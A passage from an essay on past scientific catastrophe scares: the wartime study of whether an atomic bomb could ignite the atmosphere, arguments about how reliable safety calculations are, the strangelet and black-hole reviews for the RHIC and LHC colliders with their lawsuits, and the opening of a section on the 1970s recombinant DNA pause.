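Then they calculated the loss. In air this hot, the electrons have come loose from their atoms. The nuclei pass energy to the electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away without heating the air nearby. The three called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

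safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy produced per second

The fire goes out if the safety factor is above 1, and they found that it was above 1 at every temperature. It was in the thousands at the lower temperatures but fell as the air got hotter, reaching its lowest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV. At about that temperature, each nucleus produces roughly 1.3 MeV per microsecond and loses roughly 2.1.

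A margin of 1.6 is thin when life on Earth is at stake, but it applies to air at 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees, and a bomb heats the air to only a few million. The hot region would also have to be large. An alpha particle travels about 57 metres through air before it loses its energy, so much of the energy would escape from a smaller ball of hot air. A ball of that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and heating them to 10 MeV would take the entire energy of about a million Trinity bombs. The three estimated that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available for this, which raises the requirement to about 100 million bombs.

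They were less comfortable about future hydrogen bombs, which would be far more powerful and lose less of their energy as radiation. For these, they also relied on the fact that in a very large ball of hot air, X-rays hit electrons on their way out and on average take energy from them, which cools the air even faster. A ball large enough to trap the radiation would not sustain the fire either, because filling the space with radiation at such a temperature takes far more energy than the nitrogen can supply.

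The three concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but left open a remote chance that the air might burn in some less simple way than they had modelled. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. They wanted more work on the subject because the argument was complicated and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

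### Later checks

The experiments came in the early 1950s, while the United States was developing the hydrogen bomb. Alexander Zucker used a small particle accelerator at Y-12, a nuclear plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke write that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the data mattered. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. The atmosphere did not ignite in 1961 when the Soviet Union set off a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity.

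The physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear in 1975, and the US government asked the Livermore weapons laboratory to look at it again. The laboratory's director replied in a letter, Batzel (1975), *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. His staff had simulated a 375-megaton explosion with reaction rates set far higher than anyone had measured. The reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy. Batzel also pointed out that even if all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused, the equilibrium temperature would be less than 1.5 thousand electronvolts, or about 17 million degrees. This is thousands of times too cool to sustain the reaction, and the limit doesn't depend on how readily nitrogen fuses.

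Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, later asked what it would take to ignite the oceans. They found that a bomb of 20 million megatons could do it if seawater had twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it does.

The fear was therefore a false alarm, but it gives little support for dismissing a new alarm because earlier ones were false. The physicists dismissed this one because they had worked through the mechanism, and they did much of that work before the test.

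### Three in a million

People often tell the story as one of scientists gambling with the planet, largely because of an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. Buck reported him as saying that it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and calculation put it slightly lower. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.)

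No known calculation gives either number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, re-examined LA-602 and found no estimate of the risk, nor any result from which one could be derived. Teller and his colleagues had compared the rates of energy gain and loss. A safety factor of 1.6 means that losses are 60% larger than gains, and we can't turn that into a probability without knowing how likely the inputs are to be wrong, and by how much.

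Bethe rejected the figure too, though he explained it differently at different times. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, in an answer passed to Kent through a colleague, he suggested Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large. He also believed Compton had never seen the calculations. Kent suspects Compton did give the figure, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look reckless. If so, Compton seems to have thought a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone was about the largest risk worth taking for the bomb.

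### What a safety calculation can establish

Bethe was right that the atmosphere would not burn. But he could have been wrong, and a calculation cannot include the chance that it is itself mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this problem, which they developed with the safety reports on particle colliders in mind:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

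The only figure that a safety report can provide is P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe (X) if the safety argument is sound (A). The public wants to know P(X), the chance of catastrophe all things considered.

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so you give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. Even if it is unsound, you think the catastrophe is unlikely, and put that chance at 1 in 1,000 as well. Then

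P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the risk in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

The chance of a serious flaw may even be higher than 1 in 1,000. Journals retract only about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but in one statistical model that Ord and colleagues cite, the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors. Hospital staff get the drug dose wrong in about 1 or 2% of cases, even though they know that a mistake can kill.

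This evidence is only loosely related to nuclear physics, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be more reliable. Many of these errors also don't change the paper's main conclusion. But a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it.

### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues also give an example from nuclear weapons. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

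The usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat, is that the designers left out a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. When neutrons hit lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly ignored lithium-7, which also produces tritium if the neutrons are fast enough.

This explanation now appears to be false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern calculations at Los Alamos, where both work, attribute only a minor part of the yield to lithium-7. Colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own software. The explanation was plausible because physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time, and their estimate of how much tritium it produces rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers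 made a mistake elsewhere, perhaps in describing how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, but say the real reason may never be known.

Castle Bravo is still a good example of experts making a dangerous mistake in a calculation they had every reason to get right. The correction arguably makes it a better example, because the wrong explanation persisted for decades, even in internal Los Alamos documents.

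An error of a factor of two would also wipe out a safety factor of 1.6. But the designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the yield accurately, so they could miss in either direction. Teller and his colleagues had deliberately exaggerated the danger, so an error would first have had to cancel out those exaggerations. Their margin was also far larger than 1.6 at temperatures a bomb could actually produce. Castle Bravo shows that good weapons physicists can be wrong by a factor of two, but it isn't evidence that they can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

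### If the argument is unsound

There is a good reply to all this, which is that a flaw in a safety argument does not make the disaster likely. If somebody had found a mistake in LA-602 in 1946, nitrogen would not have become any easier to burn. The formula allows for this through P(X|not A), but Ord and colleagues admit that this number is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. Their 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table keeps the other numbers from the example and changes only this one:

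| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Overall chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The choice of row depends on what other reasons there are to expect safety, and for the atmosphere there turned out to be several. Bethe recalled that physicists later found it very difficult to ignite even deuterium with an atomic bomb, and deuterium fuses far more easily than nitrogen. Batzel added that stars have contained hot nitrogen for billions of years, yet astronomers have never seen signs of the abnormally fast reactions needed to ignite the air. These reasons would hold even if LA-602 contained a mistake, so the bottom rows are the most sensible ones here. In 1942 there were fewer such reasons. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the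 risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They see no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. Teller's question was different because he had described a mechanism.

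They also apply the argument to their own method. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The overall risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

The correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. If a sound argument gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, adding the one in a million from the example changes almost nothing, so it is more useful to examine the 10% estimate.

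## Black holes and strangelets from particle colliders

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. As with the first atomic bomb, some people asked whether the experiment could destroy the world, but this time the public heard about the question beforehand.

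*Scientific American* ran an article about RHIC in March and received many worried letters, according to Wong's *The Safety of Strangelets*. In July the magazine printed one from a reader named Walter Wagner, who asked whether the collisions might make small black holes that would swallow the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that this was not credible. But he added that RHIC might make strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, and he called this "a speculative but quite respectable possibility". He also wrote that a strangelet disaster was not plausible, but within weeks the *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". According to the law professor Eric Johnson in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Wilczek seems to have started the strangelet scare while trying to end the one about black holes.

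Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek to look into the matter. They finished a first version of their review in September 1999 and later revised it under the title *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC*.

### Three ways to destroy the Earth

"Review of Speculative 'Disaster Scenarios' at RHIC" considered whether the collider might make a black hole, shift empty space into a different state, or make a dangerous strangelet.

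They first pointed out that the total energy of a collision is a poor measure of its danger. Two gold nuclei collide at RHIC with about 40 TeV (trillion electronvolts), or about six millionths of a joule. A fast baseball pitch carries roughly 20 million times as much. RHIC is unusual because it concentrates its energy in a tiny space.

For black holes, even that concentration is far too low. The strength of gravity in a collision depends on

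k = 2GM ÷ Rc²

where M is the mass (or the equivalent energy), R is the size of the region that contains it, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. A black hole forms when k reaches 1. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that all the energy ended up in a region much smaller than a nucleus, and gave k as 10⁻²². (The values they list actually give about 10⁻³³, so their slip makes the danger look larger than it is.) They thought that an accelerator powerful enough to come anywhere near 1 was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

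The second disaster is vacuum decay. Physicists think empty space can exist in more than one state, a bit like water, which can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. If our vacuum is unstable in this way, a violent enough collision might set off a change that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Theory suggested RHIC's collisions were much too weak to do this, but the four did not think theory alone could settle the matter.

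They relied instead on cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Cosmic rays have been colliding with each other for billions of years, often with more energy than any machine can produce. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated how many of these collisions had happened close enough and long enough ago for a vacuum decay to have reached us by now. The answer for heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy was about 10⁴⁷. RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance that one of them would destroy the universe could be no more than about

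2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

This bound is an upper limit on the probability, based on what people have observed. If only nuclei as heavy as gold count, the bound rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still tiny, because those nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. But nobody could have survived a vacuum decay to observe it, which complicates the inference.

### How a strangelet could eat the Earth

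The risk from strangelets took more work to assess. Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quarks, up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays very quickly. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter with a large share of strange quarks might nonetheless be more stable than ordinary matter. Ordinary nuclei wouldn't turn into it spontaneously, because many of their quarks would have to change at once.

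Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions that would all have to hold for a collider to be dangerous:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk, without the crushing pressure inside a neutron star. Physicists have searched for stable strange matter and found none.
- Very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm. Theory suggests that small lumps are less stable than large ones, for the same kind of reason that light nuclei are less stable than iron.
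- A collision between heavy nuclei can make such a lump.
- The most stable form of strange matter has a negative electric charge. Strange quarks are negative, but they are also heavy, so strange matter should contain too few of them to be negative overall.

If all four conditions held, the negatively charged strangelet would come to rest in the material around the collider and attract a positively charged nucleus. It would absorb some of the nucleus and become positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract the next nucleus. The bigger it got, the faster it would capture electrons, so it would grow exponentially. The four physicists knew of no absolute barrier that would stop it. Rees has described the end result as an inert sphere about a hundred metres across.

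A positively charged strangelet would be harmless on Earth because it would repel other nuclei, just as they repel each other.

The third condition is probably the hardest to meet. A strangelet is cold compared with the fireball of a collision, and physicists have compared making one there to making an ice cube in a furnace. The four also made a rough estimate. Earlier experiments showed that adding one more proton or neutron to a clump of nuclear matter makes it about 50 times rarer. Adding one unit of strangeness (in effect, one strange quark) makes it perhaps another 5 times rarer. A negative strangelet as heavy as 20 protons would need 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a clump of two particles, so a strangelet of this kind needs 18 more, and its chance of forming in one collision is about

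0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶.

Over RHIC's planned lifetime, that comes to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Even this is an overestimate, because it assumes that the right particles always rearrange into strange matter once they come together.

### The evidence from the Moon

The four also wanted evidence that depended less on theory. The Moon has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to protect it, so cosmic-ray iron nuclei are constantly hitting iron nuclei on its surface. About 6 × 10¹⁰ of these collisions happen every second at or above the energy of the AGS, an older accelerator at Brookhaven. The Moon is about 5 billion years old, or 1.5 × 10¹⁷ seconds, which makes

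6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 10²⁸ collisions.

None of them has turned the Moon into strange matter.

It is tempting to divide RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by 10²⁸ and announce a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. But collisions on the Moon differ from those at RHIC in an important way. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so anything the collision makes keeps flying forward and may break up in the lunar soil. At RHIC, two nuclei with equal and opposite speeds meet head-on, and a strangelet could come out almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the number of lunar collisions by a million. The bound then depends on which natural collisions count as similar enough to RHIC's:

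| Collisions that count | Number on the Moon | After allowing for break-up | Upper limit on the chance of disaster at RHIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | no limit |

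"Gold" here includes other nuclei of about the same weight. The four took the first row most seriously, because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was heavy enough. In the last row, the Moon has had only as many useful collisions as RHIC would produce, so its survival does not help show that RHIC is safe.

Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz, physicists at the European particle physics laboratory CERN, got around the break-up problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in deep space. Some of these collisions are nearly head-on, and any slow strangelet they produced would eventually drift into a cloud of gas that was forming a star. It would convert the star into strange matter, in an explosion that would look like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this, the three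 calculated that the chance of disaster at RHIC was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million.

This bound also fails if a strangelet lasts long enough to start converting the Earth into strange matter, about a ten-millionth of a second, but not the millions of years it would need to end up in a star. Jaffe and colleagues considered this scenario highly contrived, but conceded that, on worst-case assumptions, observation alone could not provide a completely satisfactory limit.

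### Kent's criticism

Kent, the Cambridge physicist who also looked into Compton's three in a million, thought that the people reassuring the public had misunderstood their own numbers. If you have swum in a lake 100 times without meeting a crocodile, you can be fairly confident that the chance of meeting one is below about 3% per swim. That figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true chance may well be zero, but a bound that high doesn't show that the lake is safe for children.

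The same is true of the 1 in 50 million. It is only an upper limit, and Kent stressed that if current physics is right, the true risk is zero. His question was whether the limit would be reassuring by itself, without any help from theory. To find out, he asked whether we would accept the risk if it were exactly as high as the limit allows. About 6 billion people were alive at the time, so the expected number of deaths would be

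0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120.

Nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Kent argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people, since risk analysts usually assume that people dislike gambling with large losses. The 1 in 100,000 probability in the table allows 60,000 expected deaths. De Rujula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. I find his objection hard to understand, since you can't judge how bad a risk is from its small probability without knowing what is at stake.

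Kent also compared the bounds with existing safety rules. Under British policy on nuclear waste, the target was to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. An equally strict limit for an accident that kills everyone would be around 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If future generations count too, he thought the limit might need to be 10⁻²².

Some of the reassuring statements were plainly wrong. The CERN physicists wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound on the risk was 1 in 50 million for a ten-year run, and 500 million years is 50 million such runs, so the bound did not rule out that RHIC would probably destroy the Earth in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven report described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

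After Kent complained, Jaffe and colleagues revised their report. They recalculated the lunar bounds, which became ten times tighter, and dropped the comforting descriptions. They also said that the bounds were not central to their case and that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response, but it troubled him that the US government had, as he understood it, authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and that Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version in April 2003.

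Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had already played devil's advocate and looked for gaps in the bounds. Gold-gold collisions on the Moon are the closest match to those at RHIC, but they give no bound. If only collisions like these can make dangerous strangelets, every row of the table is useless. Kent also argued that positively charged strangelets, which are otherwise harmless, might start a runaway reaction inside the Sun, where the pressure would overcome their electric repulsion. He therefore suggested handling old detector parts carefully if anyone wanted to reuse them in spacecraft.

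In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that even the stated limits were a little optimistic. Each limit is the risk level at which you would expect cosmic rays to have made one dangerous strangelet on the Moon so far. At that level, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk that high. For 95% confidence, the limits have to be three times as high.

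One reasonable objection to Kent's standard is that it leaves out the benefits of the experiment, which might include discoveries that save lives. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN also discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that we don't usually treat natural risks as permission to add avoidable ones. For example, an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

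### The case from theory

Jaffe and colleagues' better reply was that theory alone rules out the danger. They wrote that anyone willing to make arbitrarily bad assumptions about physics can get around any bound on the risk, but that doing so doesn't make a dangerous strangelet more likely. A disaster would still require several robust theoretical arguments to be wrong at once.

I think this is right, but it depends on how wrong the arguments could be. Kent noted that scientists often ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being true, which is sensible in everyday research but reckless when the planet is at stake. If each of the four conditions independently had a 1% chance of holding, the chance of all four would be 1 in 100 million. That still means 60 expected deaths, so it isn't enough to show that each condition is unlikely.

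The argument about production is much stronger, since it puts the odds of making a dangerous strangelet at 2 × 10⁻³⁵ even if the other conditions hold. The model behind that estimate could be wrong, and this possibility matters far more than the figure itself, as in Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed safety arguments. But the model would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to undermine the argument, and it agreed with experiments at the AGS, which looked for strangelets and found none.

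It also came to look less likely that a strangelet could have the negative charge needed to make it dangerous. Wong reports that Jes Madsen, a physicist at the University of Aarhus, found that medium-sized strangelets must be positive. Madsen argued that light ones are extremely unstable and heavy ones are hard to make in a collision. Wong thought this should remove any remaining doubts. The result is still theoretical, but it gives another reason to doubt that a collider could produce a dangerous strangelet.

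RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 and ran for more than twenty years without harm.

### Black holes return at the LHC

By then CERN was building a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in a circular tunnel 27 kilometres around. It would collide protons at up to 14 TeV. (It would also collide lead nuclei, which raised the strangelet question again, but most of the new worry was about protons and black holes.)

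Normally, 14 TeV is about a million billion times too little energy to make a black hole. But in 2001, Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas proposed that the LHC might make one every second, and Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg published a similar prediction. They were exploring the idea that space has extra dimensions, too small for us to notice. In ordinary space, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. If there are n extra dimensions, then at distances smaller than their size it follows

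force ∝ 1 ÷ r²⁺ⁿ

where r is the distance between two particles. Gravity would therefore grow much faster than expected as the particles came very close together, and colliding protons might collapse into a black hole after all. The "pipe dream" in the RHIC report had lasted about two years.

Most physicists who liked this idea expected the black holes to vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking had argued in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and lose mass, and that smaller ones are hotter and lose it faster. A black hole from the LHC would be far smaller than an atomic nucleus and should disappear in a burst of particles. A 2003 CERN safety study relied on this argument to conclude that black holes posed no conceivable risk.

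But nobody has observed Hawking radiation. Johnson describes how a few physicists and mathematicians began to question the theory behind it. The most important was William Unruh, who had helped establish the theory. He and Ralf Schützhold wrote in 2004 that whether real black holes emit this radiation "remains an open question". Unruh later told the *New York Times* that critics of the LHC had missed his point, and that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate. Still, CERN could no longer say evaporation was beyond dispute, and somebody had to work out what would happen if the black holes were stable.

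The obvious answer was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth with at least as much energy for billions of years without destroying it. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 100,000 TeV to match a 14 TeV collision between two moving protons when it hits a stationary one, and cosmic rays with that much energy do reach the Earth.

This argument has the same problem as the one about strangelets on the Moon. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep the cosmic ray's momentum. After a collision equivalent to one at the LHC, its total energy would be about 7,500 times what it would have at rest, and its speed would be within about one part in 100 million of the speed of light. If it had an electric charge, it would pull on the electrons and nuclei around it and slow down. But a neutral one would be so small that it would hardly ever hit anything and would pass straight through the Earth. At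 the LHC, the momenta of the two protons mostly cancel, so some black holes might come out slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The Earth's survival therefore doesn't rule out danger from stable, neutral black holes.

### Eight white dwarfs

In 2007, Giddings teamed up with Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, to close this gap. Johnson describes in detail their paper, "Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes".

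Giddings and Mangano began with how fast a trapped black hole would grow. Its gravity would be far too weak to suck in everything nearby. Matter is mostly empty space, and at first the black hole would have to run directly into a quark or an electron to absorb it. How quickly its growth would speed up depends on the number of dimensions, counting time as one of them. With seven dimensions, the Earth would last at least six billion years, by which time the Sun will probably have swallowed it. With more dimensions, it would last even longer. But with five, they could only guarantee 300,000 years, and they did not consider that or the figure for six long enough.

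For those cases they turned to dead stars, which could stop a fast black hole. A white dwarf packs about as much matter as the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. A neutron star is denser still, and a tablespoon of it weighs billions of tonnes. A black hole crossing one of these stars would hit far more matter than it would inside the Earth, so it could slow down, get stuck and begin to absorb the star. If cosmic rays make stable black holes that could destroy the Earth in less than the Sun's lifetime, those black holes should already have destroyed old stars of this kind.

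Neutron stars are less useful as evidence than their density suggests, because many have strong magnetic fields that can slow incoming cosmic rays so much that the collisions no longer match those at the LHC. White dwarfs can have the same problem, and some aren't dense enough to stop a black hole. But Giddings and Mangano found eight known white dwarfs with the right mass, weak enough magnetic fields and sufficient age. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes at the LHC.

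This is a good argument because it holds even if Hawking was wrong about evaporation. It also uses the same assumption that caused the worry, since if protons at 14 TeV can make black holes, so can cosmic rays. To believe in the disaster, you would have to think that extra dimensions of the right kind exist, that black holes don't evaporate, that some are neutral, and that the calculation about white dwarfs is wrong.

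Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, thought the last of these was possible. In August 2008 he suggested that a black hole of a different kind might grow quickly in the Earth without having the same effect on a white dwarf. In his model it could release as much energy every second as 12 million tons of TNT. He also argued that black holes smaller than those Giddings and Mangano had assumed might slip through white dwarfs, and that physics couldn't reliably predict how such small ones would behave. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days that he had applied a formula inconsistently, which Plaga denied. According to Johnson, by late 2009 they had still not responded to the argument about smaller black holes. Plaga claimed only that a risk remained, not that the LHC would destroy the world, and he suggested raising the collider's energy in small steps.

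### CERN's safety review

CERN's management set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group in 2007. Its five members, including Mangano, were all physicists from CERN's own theory division. Their 2008 report relied on work by Giddings and Mangano. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee reviewed and endorsed the report, as did a committee of the American Physical Society.

Johnson noticed that the conclusion was worded with more certainty each time somebody passed it on. Giddings and Mangano had found no significant risk. The safety group said there was "no conceivable danger", and the policy committee called the group's work "proof" that excluded any possibility of danger. The safety group also presented the Earth's survival as strong evidence, even though Giddings and Mangano had explained why it wasn't enough to rule out danger from stable black holes. In Johnson's view, physicists repeatedly declared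 an argument beyond doubt, quietly abandoned it when someone found a weakness, and presented the next one with the same confidence.

I think he is right about the confidence but a little unfair about the changes. The RHIC report dismissed black holes before anyone had predicted that colliders could make them if extra dimensions exist. When the theory changed, physicists did more work, as we should want them to. The evaporation argument also remained a good one, even after the safety group stopped relying on it.

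The concern that the safety reviews were done by physicists with a stake in the colliders is harder to dismiss. CERN had spent billions on the LHC, and particle physicists remembered that the US Congress had cancelled a larger collider in Texas in 1993, after spending $2 billion on it. Francesco Calogero, a physicist who had worked on nuclear disarmament, complained during the RHIC debate that many colleagues seemed to care more about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively, though he agreed that RHIC could not make black holes. Kent suggested using two teams, one to argue that the experiment was safe and the other to look for flaws in that argument.

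### The lawsuits

Opponents of the LHC sued in several places, and Johnson describes how each case failed. A Swiss court dismissed one in 2008 because a treaty makes CERN immune from lawsuits in Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt, in a short email that gave no reasons. In Germany, the plaintiffs wanted the government to use its CERN membership to stop the machine from running at full power. They lost and appealed to the Constitutional Court, which rejected their appeal in 2010.

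Walter Wagner, whose letter had started the RHIC affair, and Luis Sancho filed a lawsuit in Hawaii. They couldn't easily sue CERN itself, so they sued the US Department of Energy, which had helped to fund the LHC. They argued that American law required the department to study the environmental effects first. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that the American contribution was too small for this law to apply and dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. She nonetheless wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010.

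None of these courts decided whether the LHC was safe. Johnson asked what a judge should do if one ever had to, and found that the usual methods fail. An American court can order a temporary halt if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer much more without the order than the defendant would with it. The end of the world easily outweighs a delay to an experiment, so the ruling depends on whether the questions are serious. A judge can't check the physics, and may have only ten days before the hearing. The experts all have a stake in the outcome, because they fear for either their careers or their lives. Courts also prefer testable scientific claims, and testing this one requires turning on the machine.

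Cost-benefit analysis doesn't help much either, because the harm is so large that even a tiny probability of it can outweigh the benefits. Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, tried this for RHIC in a 2004 book and concluded that the collider was probably not worth the risk.

Johnson found a useful precedent in a 1940s dispute between a railway and a coal company in Kentucky. The company was removing the coal pillars that held up its mine, and the railway feared a landslide onto its tracks. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge thought a deadly accident was too unlikely to justify stopping the work, but the appeals court reversed him and wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

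Taken literally, that rule would also ban railways, since every railway eventually causes a death. Johnson's own proposal is more practical. Since judges can't assess the physics, he wants them to assess how people produced the safety case. They would ask whether its theoretical foundations might be defective, whether the scientific work might contain mistakes, and whether the people involved might have been credulous, careless, biased or subject to outside influence.

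A judge could have used these questions to find real problems with the first RHIC report, including its misused bounds and the presence on its committee of Wilczek, who was already defending the experiment in public. Those problems did not make strangelets any more dangerous, so the method is much more useful for deciding whether to ask for a second opinion than for deciding whether to stop the collider.

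### What the LHC has found

In August 2008, the CERN physicist John Ellis told his colleagues that the best way to end the argument was to get the LHC working, and that within weeks everyone would know the safety group had been right. Johnson objected that this reasoning made no sense for stable black holes, because they would take a long time to grow.

In September 2008, a faulty electrical connection punctured the LHC's cooling system and tore part of the machine from the floor. Collisions began in late 2009. CERN ran the LHC at half its design energy at first and then raised the energy in steps, much as Plaga had asked, though for a different reason.

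The LHC has since run at up to 13.6 TeV. Physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson, their main target, in 2012. They have also searched for the bursts of particles that evaporating black holes would leave behind, and for other signs of extra dimensions, and have found neither. These results make it less likely that the LHC can produce black holes at all, although a stable black hole would not leave such a burst.

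The world's survival since then is weaker evidence. It counts against a calculation by Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, that the Earth might end a little over five years after the first full-energy collisions, because the LHC has run close to full energy since 2015. But it can't rule out a black hole that would take at least 300,000 years to destroy the Earth, so we still depend on the evidence from white dwarfs to rule that out.

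Both alarms were almost certainly false. Nobody prevented a disaster by changing the colliders, and there are good physical reasons to think the colliders would never have caused one.

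## Recombinant DNA: a pause followed by no disaster

Brookhaven and CERN kept building their colliders while people argued about whether they were safe, but molecular biologists with a similar worry agreed in 1974 to postpone certain experiments with DNA. They could not rule out that a laboratory bacterium carrying new genes would spread disease. They resumed the next year under strict rules, which they relaxed a few years later, and the feared diseases never appeared. People who distrust precautions now cite the case as a false alarm, while people who favour them cite it as a model of caution.

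### The experiment that Paul Berg put off

By the early 1970s biologists had enzymes that cut DNA at particular points. Some leave ends that stick to any DNA cut the same way, so a researcher can join pieces from species that could never interbreed. The joined DNA is called recombinant DNA. If one of the pieces is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, a bacterium that takes it in will copy the foreign genes too. By 1974 researchers had put toad and fruit fly DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

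The alarm started before any of this was easy. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and a microbiologist there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack was afraid that *E. coli* carrying the virus's genes might get into the people who worked with it. Berg asked other scientists what they thought and then put off the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*, as Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes. (Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, from 1975 to 1981, so he is partly writing about his own decisions.)

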